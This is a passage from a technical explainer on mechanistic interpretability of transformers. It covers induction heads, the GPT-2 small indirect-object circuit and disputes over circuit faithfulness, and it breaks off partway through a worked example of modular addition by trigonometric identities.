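| K-composition | What an earlier position can match | W_QK^h W_OV^g | ‖W_QK^h W_OV^g‖ / (‖W_QK^h‖ ‖W_OV^g‖) |
| V-composition | What the later head copies | W_OV^h W_OV^g | ‖W_OV^h W_OV^g‖ / (‖W_OV^h‖ ‖W_OV^g‖) |

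The double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If the earlier head writes to one dimension of the stream and the later head reads its keys from another, the K-composition score is 0. If both use the same single dimension, it is 1. Random matrices also overlap a little, so the researchers subtract the average score for random matrices of the same shape. A high score means the weights allow one head to affect another, but it doesn't show that this happens on real text.

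The first published measurement was wrong because a programming error multiplied the matrices in a different order, which can change the Frobenius norm but not the eigenvalues. The original diagram showed K-composition with a single first-layer head and almost nothing else. The corrected diagram still showed that connection, but it also showed two of the second-layer heads drawing on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

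V-composition produces what Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. Its attention pattern is the product A^h A^g and its copying matrix is W_OV^h W_OV^g, so the pair behaves like one extra head. For example, two heads that each attend one token back form a virtual head that attends two tokens back. The number of virtual heads built from two real heads grows with the square of the number of layers.

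To measure how much virtual heads matter, the researchers saved all the attention patterns and ran the model again with those patterns, but didn't add the heads' outputs to the residual stream. This left only the direct path. They saved the heads' outputs from this second run and added them to the stream in a third, which included the paths through single heads. Any remaining difference from the full model came from virtual heads, and in their two-layer model it was small. They expected virtual heads to matter more in larger models.

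### "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs"

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to illustrate the induction task. Suppose the text splits into six tokens. The circuit's first head, a previous-token head in layer one, attends from every position to the one before it and copies that token into the residual stream. The second head, an induction head in layer two, builds its keys from these copies.

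| Position | Token | Mark left by the first head | Matches the query "Durs" at position 6? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vernon | none | no |
| 2 | Durs | preceded by "Vernon" | no |
| 3 | ley | preceded by "Durs" | yes |
| 4 | and | preceded by "ley" | no |
| 5 | Petunia | preceded by "and" | no |
| 6 | Durs | preceded by "Petunia" | no |

At position 6, the induction head's query comes from the current token, "Durs". It matches the key at position 3, where the token is "ley" but the key contains "Durs". The head attends there, and its OV circuit copies "ley", which raises that token's logit. Position 2 also holds the token "Durs", but the head does not attend to it because its key contains "Vernon". This one-step shift in the keys makes the circuit return the next token instead of the repeated one.

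In the equations, the third term of the attention score does this work. For the previous-token head g and the induction head h, it becomes

t_iᵀ M t_(j−1), where M = W_Eᵀ W_QK^h W_OV^g W_E.

The circuit works if M gives high scores to identical tokens and the induction head's OV circuit raises the logit of whichever token it receives. Suppose, for example, that a match scores 5 and each of the five other tokens scores 0. Softmax gives "ley" e⁵ / (e⁵ + 5), or about 97 per cent of the attention. If full attention adds 4 to the logit of the copied token, the logit of "ley" rises by about 3.9.

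Elhage and colleagues tested both requirements, matching and copying, using the matrices' eigenvalues. A positive eigenvalue in the OV circuit means that some weighted group of tokens raises its own logits. All the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues for both requirements, although a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the logits of some tokens it receives. They also gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The induction heads attended to the right positions, even though knowing which words usually follow which could not have helped.

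This is enough to answer the three questions of algorithmic interpretation. The first head copies each token's identity to the next position. Its role is to make positions searchable by the token that came before them, and its algorithm is a shift by one. The second head compares the current token with these copied identities and copies the token at the matching position. Its role is to raise the logit of the answer, and its algorithm is a lookup. Together they implement the rule that if A was followed by B earlier, B is likely after A now. The rule works for any A and B, so the weights don't need to store a list of known pairs.

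The two heads combine in series, but the first affects the output only through the second head's attention pattern. It is not on the path that carries "ley" to the output. A researcher who froze the attention patterns and then ablated the first head would see almost no effect and might wrongly conclude that the head plays no role.

Another pair of heads can produce the same answer by a different algorithm. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence of a mechanism in GPT-2 that uses Q-composition. An earlier head attends from the second "Durs" to the first and copies its position, 2. The induction head moves that position forward by one and attends to position 3. This requires position information in the residual stream, which the models Elhage and colleagues studied lacked.

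The rule also becomes less strict when matches score lower. If a match scores 1 instead of 5 in the example, "ley" gets about 35 per cent of the attention and the other five positions get about 13 per cent each. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) analyses this case mathematically. The circuit counts what followed exact matches when attention weights are large, and blends in evidence from shorter matches and the general context when they are smaller. Older statistical language models used similar blending, called smoothing, for word sequences that were rare in their training data. An induction head may therefore compute a graded estimate of what comes next, with match-and-copy as the extreme case.

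### Why one layer is not enough

In a one-layer model, the key at position 3 depends on "ley" and perhaps on its position, but contains no information about the "Durs" before it. The head could learn a fixed rule that "Durs" attends to "ley", but it would then attend to any earlier "ley", whether or not "Durs" came before it, and it would need a separate rule for every pair of tokens. One-layer models do use much of their capacity for this kind of crude copying, repeating earlier tokens where general statistics make them plausible.

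*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves that a one-layer transformer would have to be exponentially larger than a two-layer one to solve this task. The proof uses communication complexity, which studies how much information separate parties must exchange to compute a joint answer. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) explains that, for a sequence of length N, a one-layer transformer therefore fails if its size stays constant or grows more slowly than N. The proof does not rule out a very large single layer, or a small one for short texts. By contrast, *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a two-layer model with only one head per layer and no MLPs that learned an induction mechanism on synthetic data.

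What a single layer lacks is a key that contains the previous token. Olsson and colleagues showed this by changing the architecture so that each head could blend neighbouring keys:

new key at j = s · k_j + (1 − s) · k_(j−1),

where training sets s between 0 and 1. With this change, one-layer models improved over the course of a text in a way that ordinary one-layer models did not, and two-layer models reached the same ability earlier in training.

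### MLPs, normalisation and spare heads

The path expansion works because attention outputs add together and each path is linear once the attention pattern is fixed. An MLP is not linear. For example, ReLU(3 − 2) is 1, while ReLU(3) + ReLU(−2) is 3. A researcher therefore cannot split an MLP's output among the heads that fed it the way the expansion splits the logits. Elhage and colleagues estimated that attention-only methods cover less than a third of a standard transformer, because MLPs hold about two-thirds of its parameters and many heads interact with them.

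Layer normalisation causes a milder problem. Most of it is a fixed linear operation that researchers can merge into neighbouring weights. But it also divides by the standard deviation of the stream, which changes with the input and rescales every path through that layer. The paths' contributions can still be added together, but paths through different layers become hard to compare.

*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) measured how much the omitted MLPs can matter. In eight small language models, ablating the strongest induction head reduced copying, but ablating the whole MLP in the same layer had a similar or larger effect. In the smallest model, the copying score fell by 1.41 without the head and by 2.16 without the MLP. Two heads are therefore not the whole circuit in such a model, although these results do not rank the head against the MLP, because an MLP block is much larger than a head.

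A whole head is too large a unit to capture some details. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) examined attention-only transformers trained on two-hop induction, a harder version of the task. Besides the directions the algorithm needs, the trained models used a few others that slightly improved accuracy by reducing attention to irrelevant tokens. Conversely, a single head is too small a unit when several heads share one attention computation.

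Larger models have many induction heads, which complicates ablation. According to *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters had 13 to 15, while models with a built-in copying head developed only 4 and copied better. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found that when some induction heads in a 160-million-parameter model weakened, others grew stronger, but this did not happen in a 14-million-parameter model. The effect of removing one head can therefore understate how much a larger model relies on induction.

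Removing a group of heads gives a clearer result. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) identified a four-head induction circuit in the language model OLMoE using artificial sequences, then ablated it on ordinary web text at points where induction should help. This affected the model's top prediction 7.5 times as much as ablating random heads from the same layers, so the circuit is also active on natural text. GPT-2 small also uses induction heads within its larger circuit for choosing a name. Barez and colleagues conclude that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models but keeps the same core, in which one layer passes context to another that uses it to retrieve a token.

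### The 2022 hypothesis about in-context learning

In-context learning is a model's use of information in its prompt to make better predictions, without any change to its weights. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in transformers of every size. They measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. Because induction circuits are hard to identify from the weights of large models, they defined an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens. Such a head attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raises that token's logit.

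The researchers followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, in-context learning rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of loss) between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and induction heads formed in the same window. The change left a bump in the overall loss curve. When the researchers ablated heads in small attention-only models, they found that almost all the in-context learning depended on induction heads.

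Some induction heads in a model with 13 billion parameters also did more than copy. One attended to the corresponding words when the text gave the same sentence in several languages. Another matched lines such as "April fish" and "January bird" by category, and placed about 65 per cent of its attention on correct examples. The same mechanism could therefore plausibly match meanings as well as exact tokens.

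The researchers rated their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but only correlational for most of the claim about large models, where they had no ablations. As a rival explanation, they suggested that models might learn to combine heads across layers at that point in training, which could produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms at once.

### Which heads few-shot learning needs

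Most research since 2025 has measured in-context learning through few-shot tasks, in which a prompt gives several worked examples and then a new question. For country capitals, the prompt might be "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" and the correct answer "Cairo". "Cairo" does not appear in the prompt, so literal copying cannot produce it.

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) identified function-vector heads, whose output carries a compact representation of the task. To find them, researchers shuffle the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer shows the task. They then replace one head's output with its average from intact prompts. If the correct answer becomes more likely, the head carries information about the task. Some but not all of these heads also behaved like induction heads on repeated random text.

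Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025). Few heads ranked in the top 2 per cent for both, but heads that scored high on one measure tended to score fairly high on the other. Ablating induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than ablating random heads did. When the top function-vector heads were spared, however, ablating induction heads in models above a billion parameters had about the same effect as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy considerably, and the gap between these two restricted ablations grew with model size.

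This helps explain apparently contrary findings. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) cites Crosbie and Shutova's result that ablating the top induction heads significantly harmed in-context learning. On Yin and Steinhardt's account, some of the ablated heads probably carried task information as well. The choice of measure matters even more. In all but the smallest models Yin and Steinhardt tested, induction heads affected the loss difference between early and late tokens more than function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed in larger models. Olsson and colleagues measured this loss difference, which is a real effect but a poor guide to few-shot accuracy.

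Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. The researchers conjectured that learning induction helps a model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism.

A training experiment weakens the conjecture. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained a billion-parameter model but ignored its errors on any token it could have predicted by continuing an earlier pair. These made up 31.7 per cent of the training tokens. By the end, the model's accuracy at repeating random tokens was 66 per cent lower than a normally trained model's. In an early comparison, ignoring errors on the same number of randomly chosen tokens had almost no effect on copying, so the drop came from the lost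 practice at induction.

On 34 few-shot tasks of the "Cairo" kind, the model with less copying averaged 19.5 per cent and the normal model 20.6. Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples by chance. After the researchers excluded such examples, the model with less copying scored 22.1 per cent and the normal model 15.1. Function-vector heads still formed, and both models acquired the ability at about the same time, but the sharp change in loss disappeared.

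This kind of few-shot learning therefore does not require strong induction heads, but weaker ones still formed and could have helped at an early stage. The main comparison used only one training run per condition, although a comparison at 2.8 billion parameters gave similar results.

Models can copy text through more than one mechanism. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that copy whole words in four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. If "waxwing" splits into "w", "ax" and "wing", an ordinary induction head promotes only the next token. The researchers patched each head's output from just before the word into a prompt that lacked the earlier copy, then measured the probability of the second token, "ax". A head that raises this probability is probably carrying the whole word. Such heads, called concept induction heads, attend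 to the end of a word, where models tend to store its meaning, rather than to the next token to be copied.

Ablating concept heads in Llama 2 made the model worse at translating and producing synonyms, but not at literal copying. Ablating token heads prevented it from copying nonsense. The model could still copy lists of English words after either ablation, because each kind of head could do this. With 32 token heads removed, the model paraphrased sentences it was supposed to repeat. The results were less clear for Pythia, another of the models tested.

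Feucht and colleagues also used patching to show how concept heads combine with function-vector heads. When they moved the concept heads' output from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt about "child" into a Japanese-to-Chinese prompt about another word, the model produced the Chinese word for "child". Moving the function-vector heads' output between translation prompts changed the language but kept the meaning. Translation therefore appears to combine a meaning from the concept heads with a language from the function-vector heads.

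How much a model relies on induction heads also depends on how it acquired its layers. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary models of up to 3 billion parameters with grown models, which start shallow and duplicate blocks of layers during training, and looped models, which run the same block several times. Duplication copied early induction heads into later layers. In the main comparison, ablating the top-ranked induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy and raised the loss on late tokens more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. Function-vector heads remained important in these models too.

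## Choosing the right name in GPT-2 small

Induction heads can also be part of larger circuits. The best-studied example completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". "Mary" is the indirect object of "gave", so Wang and colleagues called the task indirect object identification. They studied it in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. On 100,000 template sentences with varying names, places and objects, the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3 per cent of the time. The difference between the two logits was 3.56 on average, and this logit difference is the usual measure of performance on the task.

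A person could solve the task by listing the names in the sentence, crossing out any that appears twice, and giving the one that remains. Wang and colleagues argue that 26 heads carry out this procedure.

### Seven classes of heads

The heads act at a few positions in the sentence: the first "John", the word after it ("went"), the second "John", and the final "to", where the model makes its prediction.

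| Class | Heads | What it reads, and from where | What it writes | What uses the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | The first "John", from "went" | A mark that "John" came just before | Induction heads |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | The first "John", from the second | Where the first "John" is | S-inhibition heads |
| Induction | 4 | "went", from the second "John" | Where the first "John" is | S-inhibition heads |
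| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 4 | The second "John", from "to" | A signal against attending to "John" | Name movers |
| Name-mover | 3 | "Mary", from "to" | A higher logit for "Mary" | The prediction |
| Negative name-mover | 2 | "Mary", from "to" | A lower logit for "Mary" | The prediction |
| Backup name-mover | 8 | Various names, from "to" | Mostly a higher logit for "Mary", if the name movers are missing | The prediction |

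The researchers found these heads by using path patching to work backwards from the prediction. They took the replacement values from sentences with three unrelated names. Because those sentences have no repeated name, a large fall in the logit difference means the patched route carries information the task needs.

Only a few late heads had a large direct effect on the prediction. Three of them, the name movers, raised the logit difference, and on average they gave "Mary" 59 per cent of their attention. To test whether they copy names in general, the researchers passed many names through the heads' matrices. The input name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. Two other heads, the negative name movers, lowered the logit difference and passed the same test with the sign reversed.

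Path patching into the name movers' queries then revealed the S-inhibition heads. Patching all four made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The name movers would therefore copy either name without the S-inhibition heads, which steer them away from "John".

The S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John", so earlier heads must already have stored information about the first "John" at that position. Duplicate-token heads do this by matching a word to its earlier copy. Induction heads do it by attending to "went", which a previous-token head has marked as following "John". In a repeated sequence, an induction head would use this match to predict "went". Here, later heads use its output as a pointer to the first "John".

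These steps include all three kinds of composition that Elhage and colleagues described. The previous-token heads change the induction heads' keys, the induction and duplicate-token heads change the S-inhibition heads' values, and the S-inhibition heads change the name movers' queries.

### An algorithm or a list of parts

A list of 26 heads in layer order would show only which parts matter and when they act. An algorithm also specifies what information passes between the parts, so we can use it to predict what will happen if we change that information.

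Wang and colleagues tested such predictions at the S-inhibition heads. These heads could steer the name movers away from the word "John" in any position, or away from the position where "John" first appeared, regardless of the word there. They built sentences that separated the token signal from the position signal, then patched in the S-inhibition heads' outputs from these sentences. The table gives the resulting logit differences.

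| Token signal | Correct position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum fits these results fairly well:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 P + 0.99 T,

where P is 1 for a correct position signal and −1 for a reversed one, and T is 1, 0 or −1 for a correct, unrelated or reversed token signal. Both signals matter, but position matters more than twice as much. When both point the wrong way, the model prefers "John" almost as strongly as it normally prefers "Mary".

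The position signal comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Patching them with outputs from sentences where the names were in different positions had at least 88 per cent of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads directly. Using sentences with different names in the same positions had less than 8 per cent of that effect.

If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating "Mary" should make it choose the wrong name more often. When the researchers added sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, the model preferred the wrong name 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. Adding a sentence about "John" instead lowered the rate to 0.4 per cent.

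The main route therefore amounts to an algorithm that finds the repeated name, passes on its location, steers attention away from it, and copies the other name. It differs slightly from the procedure a person might follow, because no head lists the names or deletes one. Instead, the name movers attend more to the other name than to "John".

Parts of the account still list components without explaining how they work. Wang and colleagues do not know how the S-inhibition heads find the second "John" or exactly how the position signal works, and they left the role of the MLPs unexplained. The negative and backup heads are not part of the four steps, but they belong to the circuit because experiments showed that they affect the answer.

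### Backup heads and the three tests

The researchers found the backup heads when they knocked out all three name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, although they had expected the circuit to break. Other heads had taken over, and the researchers added to the circuit the eight with the largest effects that belonged to no other class. Four of these closely resemble name movers even in normal runs. Two others copy both names equally, one favours the first "John", and one attends to the second "John".

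Wang and colleagues suggest that the backups may result from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of the network and so favors redundancy. The negative heads also contributed to the recovery, because they suppressed the correct answer less after the knockout. *Copy Suppression* (2023), a later study, offers a reason by describing both negative heads as suppressing tokens that the model already predicts. Without the name movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly at that point, so the negative heads would have less to suppress. The same mechanism lets one negative head back up the other.

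Backup heads complicate the three standard tests of a circuit. On the faithfulness test, the circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so it kept 87 per cent of the model's performance. Every head passed the minimality test, some only narrowly. For each head, the researchers found a set of other heads such that, once those were removed, removing the head as well changed the logit difference by at least 1 per cent of its normal value.

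The circuit did worse on completeness. It responded much like the full model when the researchers removed the same random sets of heads, or whole classes, from both. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found some that left a gap between the circuit and the model of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the normal logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not explain them. The full model therefore has ways of doing the task that the circuit lacks.

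Testing every subset is feasible only for smaller pools of heads. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) tested all 16,384 subsets of a pool of 14 heads on 2,048 pairs of prompts, which took 33.6 million interventions per model.

Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit without the backup heads, the negative heads, and some weaker induction and duplicate-token heads. Its gap from the full model was 0.1, so it was more faithful than the circuit they proposed, but it was much easier to show that it was incomplete. Someone choosing between the two by faithfulness alone would have picked the circuit that leaves out more of what the model does.

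### How the faithfulness score depends on the ablation

The 87 per cent figure also depends on how the researchers ran the test. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) repeated it with several reasonable variations in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, and some gave scores above 100 per cent or below zero.

Wang and colleagues described specific connections between heads, but in this test they ablated whole heads, which leaves every connection among the remaining heads intact. Ablating all the connections outside the circuit matches their hypothesis more closely. With this method, and with the circuit's token positions also specified, the median score was well over 100 per cent, meaning the circuit preferred the correct name more strongly than the full model did.

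Wang and colleagues replaced ablated activations with their average over sentences with three unrelated names. When Miller and colleagues instead used activations from a single such sentence, scores were lower, but the difference was statistically significant only when they ablated heads rather than connections. Scores also fell when the test did not distinguish between token positions.

Even the order of the arithmetic affects the score. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 for both the model and the circuit, so the score is 100 per cent. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75 and 200 per cent, which average 137.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and the other order gives substantially higher scores for their circuit.

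The circuit's faithfulness also varied widely between prompts. It was higher when "John" came before "Mary" in the opening clause than when "Mary" came first. A few prompts had scores of tens of thousands of per cent, which can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

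They also showed that the choice of ablation can change which circuit is correct. They used tiny transformers whose weights are compiled from a program, so the true algorithm is known. In one of them, an edge carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the circuit must include the edge. Replacing the edge's value with its value on another input preserves the information, so the circuit can leave the edge out. Three automatic search methods had seemed to miss part of the true circuit, but they recovered it perfectly once the researchers defined the target with the same kind of ablation as the methods.

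The same reasoning applies to the name task. Ablating with an average over similar sentences preserves the information that some name should come next, so the circuit only has to choose which one. With zero ablation, the circuit would also have to determine that a name should come next. Wang and colleagues' 87 per cent therefore measures how well the circuit chooses between names.

### The same heads in a task about colours

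If the circuit is a real mechanism, other tasks might use it too. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, tested this with a task about coloured objects. A prompt might list a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, followed by a question about the pencil's colour. Each prompt also includes one solved example. GPT-2 small does poorly on this task, so they used the larger GPT-2 Medium and first reproduced the name circuit there.

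In both tasks, early heads detect a repeated word and mover heads copy the answer, but the heads between them differ. In the name task, inhibition heads reduce the mover heads' attention to the wrong name. In the colour task, Merullo and colleagues found "content gatherer" heads that supply the mover heads with information about which object the question concerns. Of the 32 most important heads across the two circuits, 25 (78 per cent) belonged to both.

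GPT-2 Medium got only 49.6 per cent of the colour questions right, although it always chose one of the three listed colours. The inhibition heads were active, but they spread their attention over all the colours instead of focusing on the wrong ones. The negative mover head was nearly inactive. When the researchers forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head to split their attention between the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent, with no new mistakes.

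The researchers had to know the answer to choose which colours to suppress, so the rise in accuracy alone is not strong evidence of a shared circuit. Intervening on the negative head alone raised accuracy to 78.1 per cent, but that head lowers the logit of whatever it attends to. The inhibition heads provide better evidence. Intervening on them alone raised accuracy to 81.5 per cent, and the mover heads responded as expected from the name circuit, attending less to the wrong colours and contributing roughly three times as much to the right answer. This suggests that the link between inhibition and mover heads works for colours as well as names.

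The circuit for completing a later year shared only 3 of its 18 components with the name circuit. In GPT-2 Large, five of the ten heads with the strongest direct effects were the same for names and colours, but in the larger GPT-2 XL none were. Several of the top heads in GPT-2 XL still acted as mover heads in both tasks, so larger models may reuse a kind of operation without reusing the same heads.

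Even different versions of the name task may not share a circuit. According to *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), Nainani and colleagues found that the model reused the name circuit on altered prompts but added some input edges. Rai, Geva and Yao found less transfer in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026). They varied features such as the number of people and the sentence structure, searched for a separate circuit for each version, and tested it on the others. Across three models, both circuits worked on each other's prompts in only 3 of 21 pairs. In 14 pairs, only one circuit worked on the other's prompts, and in 4 neither did.

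Rai and colleagues also found that a circuit for a mixture of two unrelated tasks could be about as faithful to each task as separate circuits were. High faithfulness across a dataset therefore does not show that the model uses the same mechanism for every example.

### Two subnetworks that share 4.1 per cent of their edges

Different prompts might need different circuits, but in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found very different circuits for the same prompts. They question the assumption that each ability of a language model has a unique or nearly unique mechanism.

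They call their subnetworks sheaves, a term from *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024). A sheaf is a subgraph that contributes causally to the task and can also perform it alone, with every edge outside it contributing zero. This is stricter than the usual test of a circuit, in which the rest of the network is frozen but still supplies average values or values from another prompt.

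To find a sheaf, Chen and colleagues leave the network's weights unchanged and train a mask over its edges, of which there are about 32,500. Each edge e has a trainable number l_e. The method adds random noise to this number, converts the result to a score between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function σ, and keeps the edge if the score exceeds 0.5. Training minimises the sum

L = L_fidelity + λ_s L_sparsity + λ_c L_complete + λ_o L_overlap.

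The fidelity term penalises wrong answers, and the sparsity term penalises every edge kept. The completeness term penalises a sheaf if the rest of the network can still do the task without it. The λs set the weight of each penalty. The overlap term is the new part:

L_overlap = (1/|E|) Σ_{e∈R} σ(l_e),

where E is the set of all edges and R is the set of edges in a sheaf the method has already found. Reusing one of those edges costs extra, so the search looks for a different solution.

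| | Sheaf A | Sheaf B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Share of all edges | 3.56% | 3.97% |
| Accuracy alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the network without it | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The two sheaves share 96 of the 2,351 edges found in either, an intersection over union of 4.1 per cent. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges on average, or 1.9 per cent. On eight other sets of test prompts, mostly about grammar, pairs of accurate sheaves overlapped by 5.1 to 11.0 per cent.

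The researchers then found 20 sheaves for the name task. Their average accuracy was 99.6 per cent, but of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one sheaf, only 11 appeared in all 20. Existing search methods also gave varying results. The automated method of Conmy and colleagues found different circuits depending on the order in which it examined heads in the same layer, which is arbitrary. Another method gave different circuits when only the names in the prompts changed.

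The 11 shared edges scored over 90 per cent by themselves, but they don't all seem essential. From them, Chen and colleagues extracted a path of just three edges that scored 86.7 per cent. It runs from the input to the first MLP, then to the values of head 10.7 (head 7 in layer 10), and from there to the prediction.

Head 10.7 is one of Wang and colleagues' negative name movers, which suggests how such a short path could work. With no input to its queries and keys, the head should attend equally to every position. It lowers the logit of each name it attends to, and "John" appears twice but "Mary" only once, so it would lower the logit for "John" more. That would leave "Mary" with the higher logit without any head having to locate the repeated name.

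None of these three edges is essential on its own. Removing any one from the full network left accuracy at 99.8 per cent or higher, although removing any two reduced it to about 31 per cent. When the researchers banned all three from the search, the method could no longer find a sheaf with more than 80 per cent accuracy on the whole task. It did find accurate sheaves without them when the researchers separated prompts by the order of the names. Chen and colleagues conclude that a circuit is one of many possible ways to perform a task, and they support this with a proof that relies on simplifying assumptions.

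### What a defender of the original circuit can answer

Wang and colleagues supported their circuit with more than faithfulness. They also found out what the heads attend to, what they copy, and how the answer changes when the signals between them change. A mask doesn't provide this information, even if its accuracy is perfect. Sheaves A and B show that two sets of edges can produce the right answers, but not that the network has two algorithms for finding them.

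The test that the sheaves pass is also fairly easy. A sheaf only has to score the correct name above the other name in the prompt. It does not have to match the full model's logit difference or its probabilities for other words. Such leniency can affect how much circuits overlap. With another pruning method, Chen and colleagues found that the lowest overlap between two circuits for the name task was 6.4 per cent when training rewarded only the right answer, but 34 per cent when training required the circuit to match the model's probabilities over the whole vocabulary.

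A circuit can pass an easy test with a shortcut such as counting names. If the three-edge path works this way, it should have no basis for choosing when "Mary" and "John" each appear twice. The full model still preferred the correct name 77 per cent of the time on Wang and colleagues' prompts of this kind, so it must be doing more than counting. Separating prompts by name order may allow another shortcut. If "Mary" always comes first in the opening clause, a sheaf can succeed by copying the first name without detecting any repetition.

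Chen and colleagues argue that their sheaves differ from backup heads because the sheaves are already active in normal operation. The completeness results make this doubtful. If A and B were independent routes to the answer, B should still work after A is removed. Removing A leaves 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges in place, but accuracy falls to 46.2 per cent, about chance. B must therefore depend on the edges it shares with A, or work only when other edges are not interfering with it. The training method encourages this result, because the completeness term penalises any sheaf whose removal leaves the network still able to do the task.

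Some other replies are weaker. The overlap penalty does not fully explain why the sheaves differ, because two sheaves for the name task overlapped by only 18.5 per cent without it. A and B also share 64.2 per cent of their nodes, but this is weak evidence of a common mechanism with different wiring. Each contains around 70 per cent of all nodes, so two random selections of the same sizes would share about 54 per cent.

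The 11 edges common to all 20 sheaves are harder to dismiss. Each sheaf keeps about 3 per cent of the network's edges, so the chance of even one edge appearing in all 20 random selections is practically zero. Something about the task or the network favours those edges, even though the search penalised their reuse.

Chen and colleagues still have a strong argument against using accuracy and sparsity to identify a single mechanism. The problem had already appeared on a smaller scale in Wang and colleagues' work, where a simpler circuit was more faithful than the one they preferred. The support for their preferred circuit over its rivals comes from evidence about each head's role, which is strongest for the main route and weakest for the negative and backup heads.

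A common mechanism might also be easier to find in the information that components exchange than in the edges between them. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) looked for directions in the residual stream that control the name task in six language models, including three sizes of GPT-2. Intervening on those directions reversed the answer in every model. Activity along them was also partly correlated between models, with the strongest correlation averaging 0.65, compared with 0.29 for shuffled prompts. Because the study compared different models, it does not show whether sheaves A and B use the same directions within a single model.

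## Modular addition as one algorithm for a whole network

The name circuit covers one of a network's many behaviours, so it is hard to say where the circuit ends. A network trained on a single task is better suited to the third question of algorithmic interpretation, which is what algorithm the operations form together. The usual example is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Three hours after 11 o'clock is 2 o'clock, so 11 + 3 = 2 modulo 12.

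Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. The input is a, b and an equals sign, and the model predicts the answer, c, at the equals sign. The researchers trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised those pairs, but it answered nearly all the others correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the training set. This delayed generalisation is called grokking. Memorised answers would not cover the pairs left out of training, so the network must have learned some method of adding.

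### Numbers as angles

The method places the numbers round a circle, so that adding two numbers means adding two angles. Any whole number of turns brings you back to the same point, which takes care of the wrapping. At frequency k, the number a has the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and the network stores the angle as the pair cos(wa), sin(wa). Two identities from school trigonometry combine the pairs for a and b:

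cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

A third compares the result with every possible answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc).

This last quantity equals 1 when c is the correct answer and is smaller otherwise. The network computes it at several frequencies, adds the results, and selects the c with the largest total.

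Modulo 7, we can do all this by hand. Take 3 + 6, which is 9, or 2 modulo 7. At k = 1 each step round the circle is 360/7, or about 51.4 degrees, so 3 is at 154.3 degrees and 6 is at 308.6. The first two identities give

cos(w(a + b)) ≈ (−0.90)(0.62) − (0.43)(−0.78) ≈ −0.22

sin(w(a + b)) ≈ (0.43)(0.62) + (−0.90)(−0.78) ≈ 0.97

These are the cosine and sine of 102.9 degrees, the angle for 2. Comparing that angle with each c, and repeating the calculation at k = 2, gives these scores:

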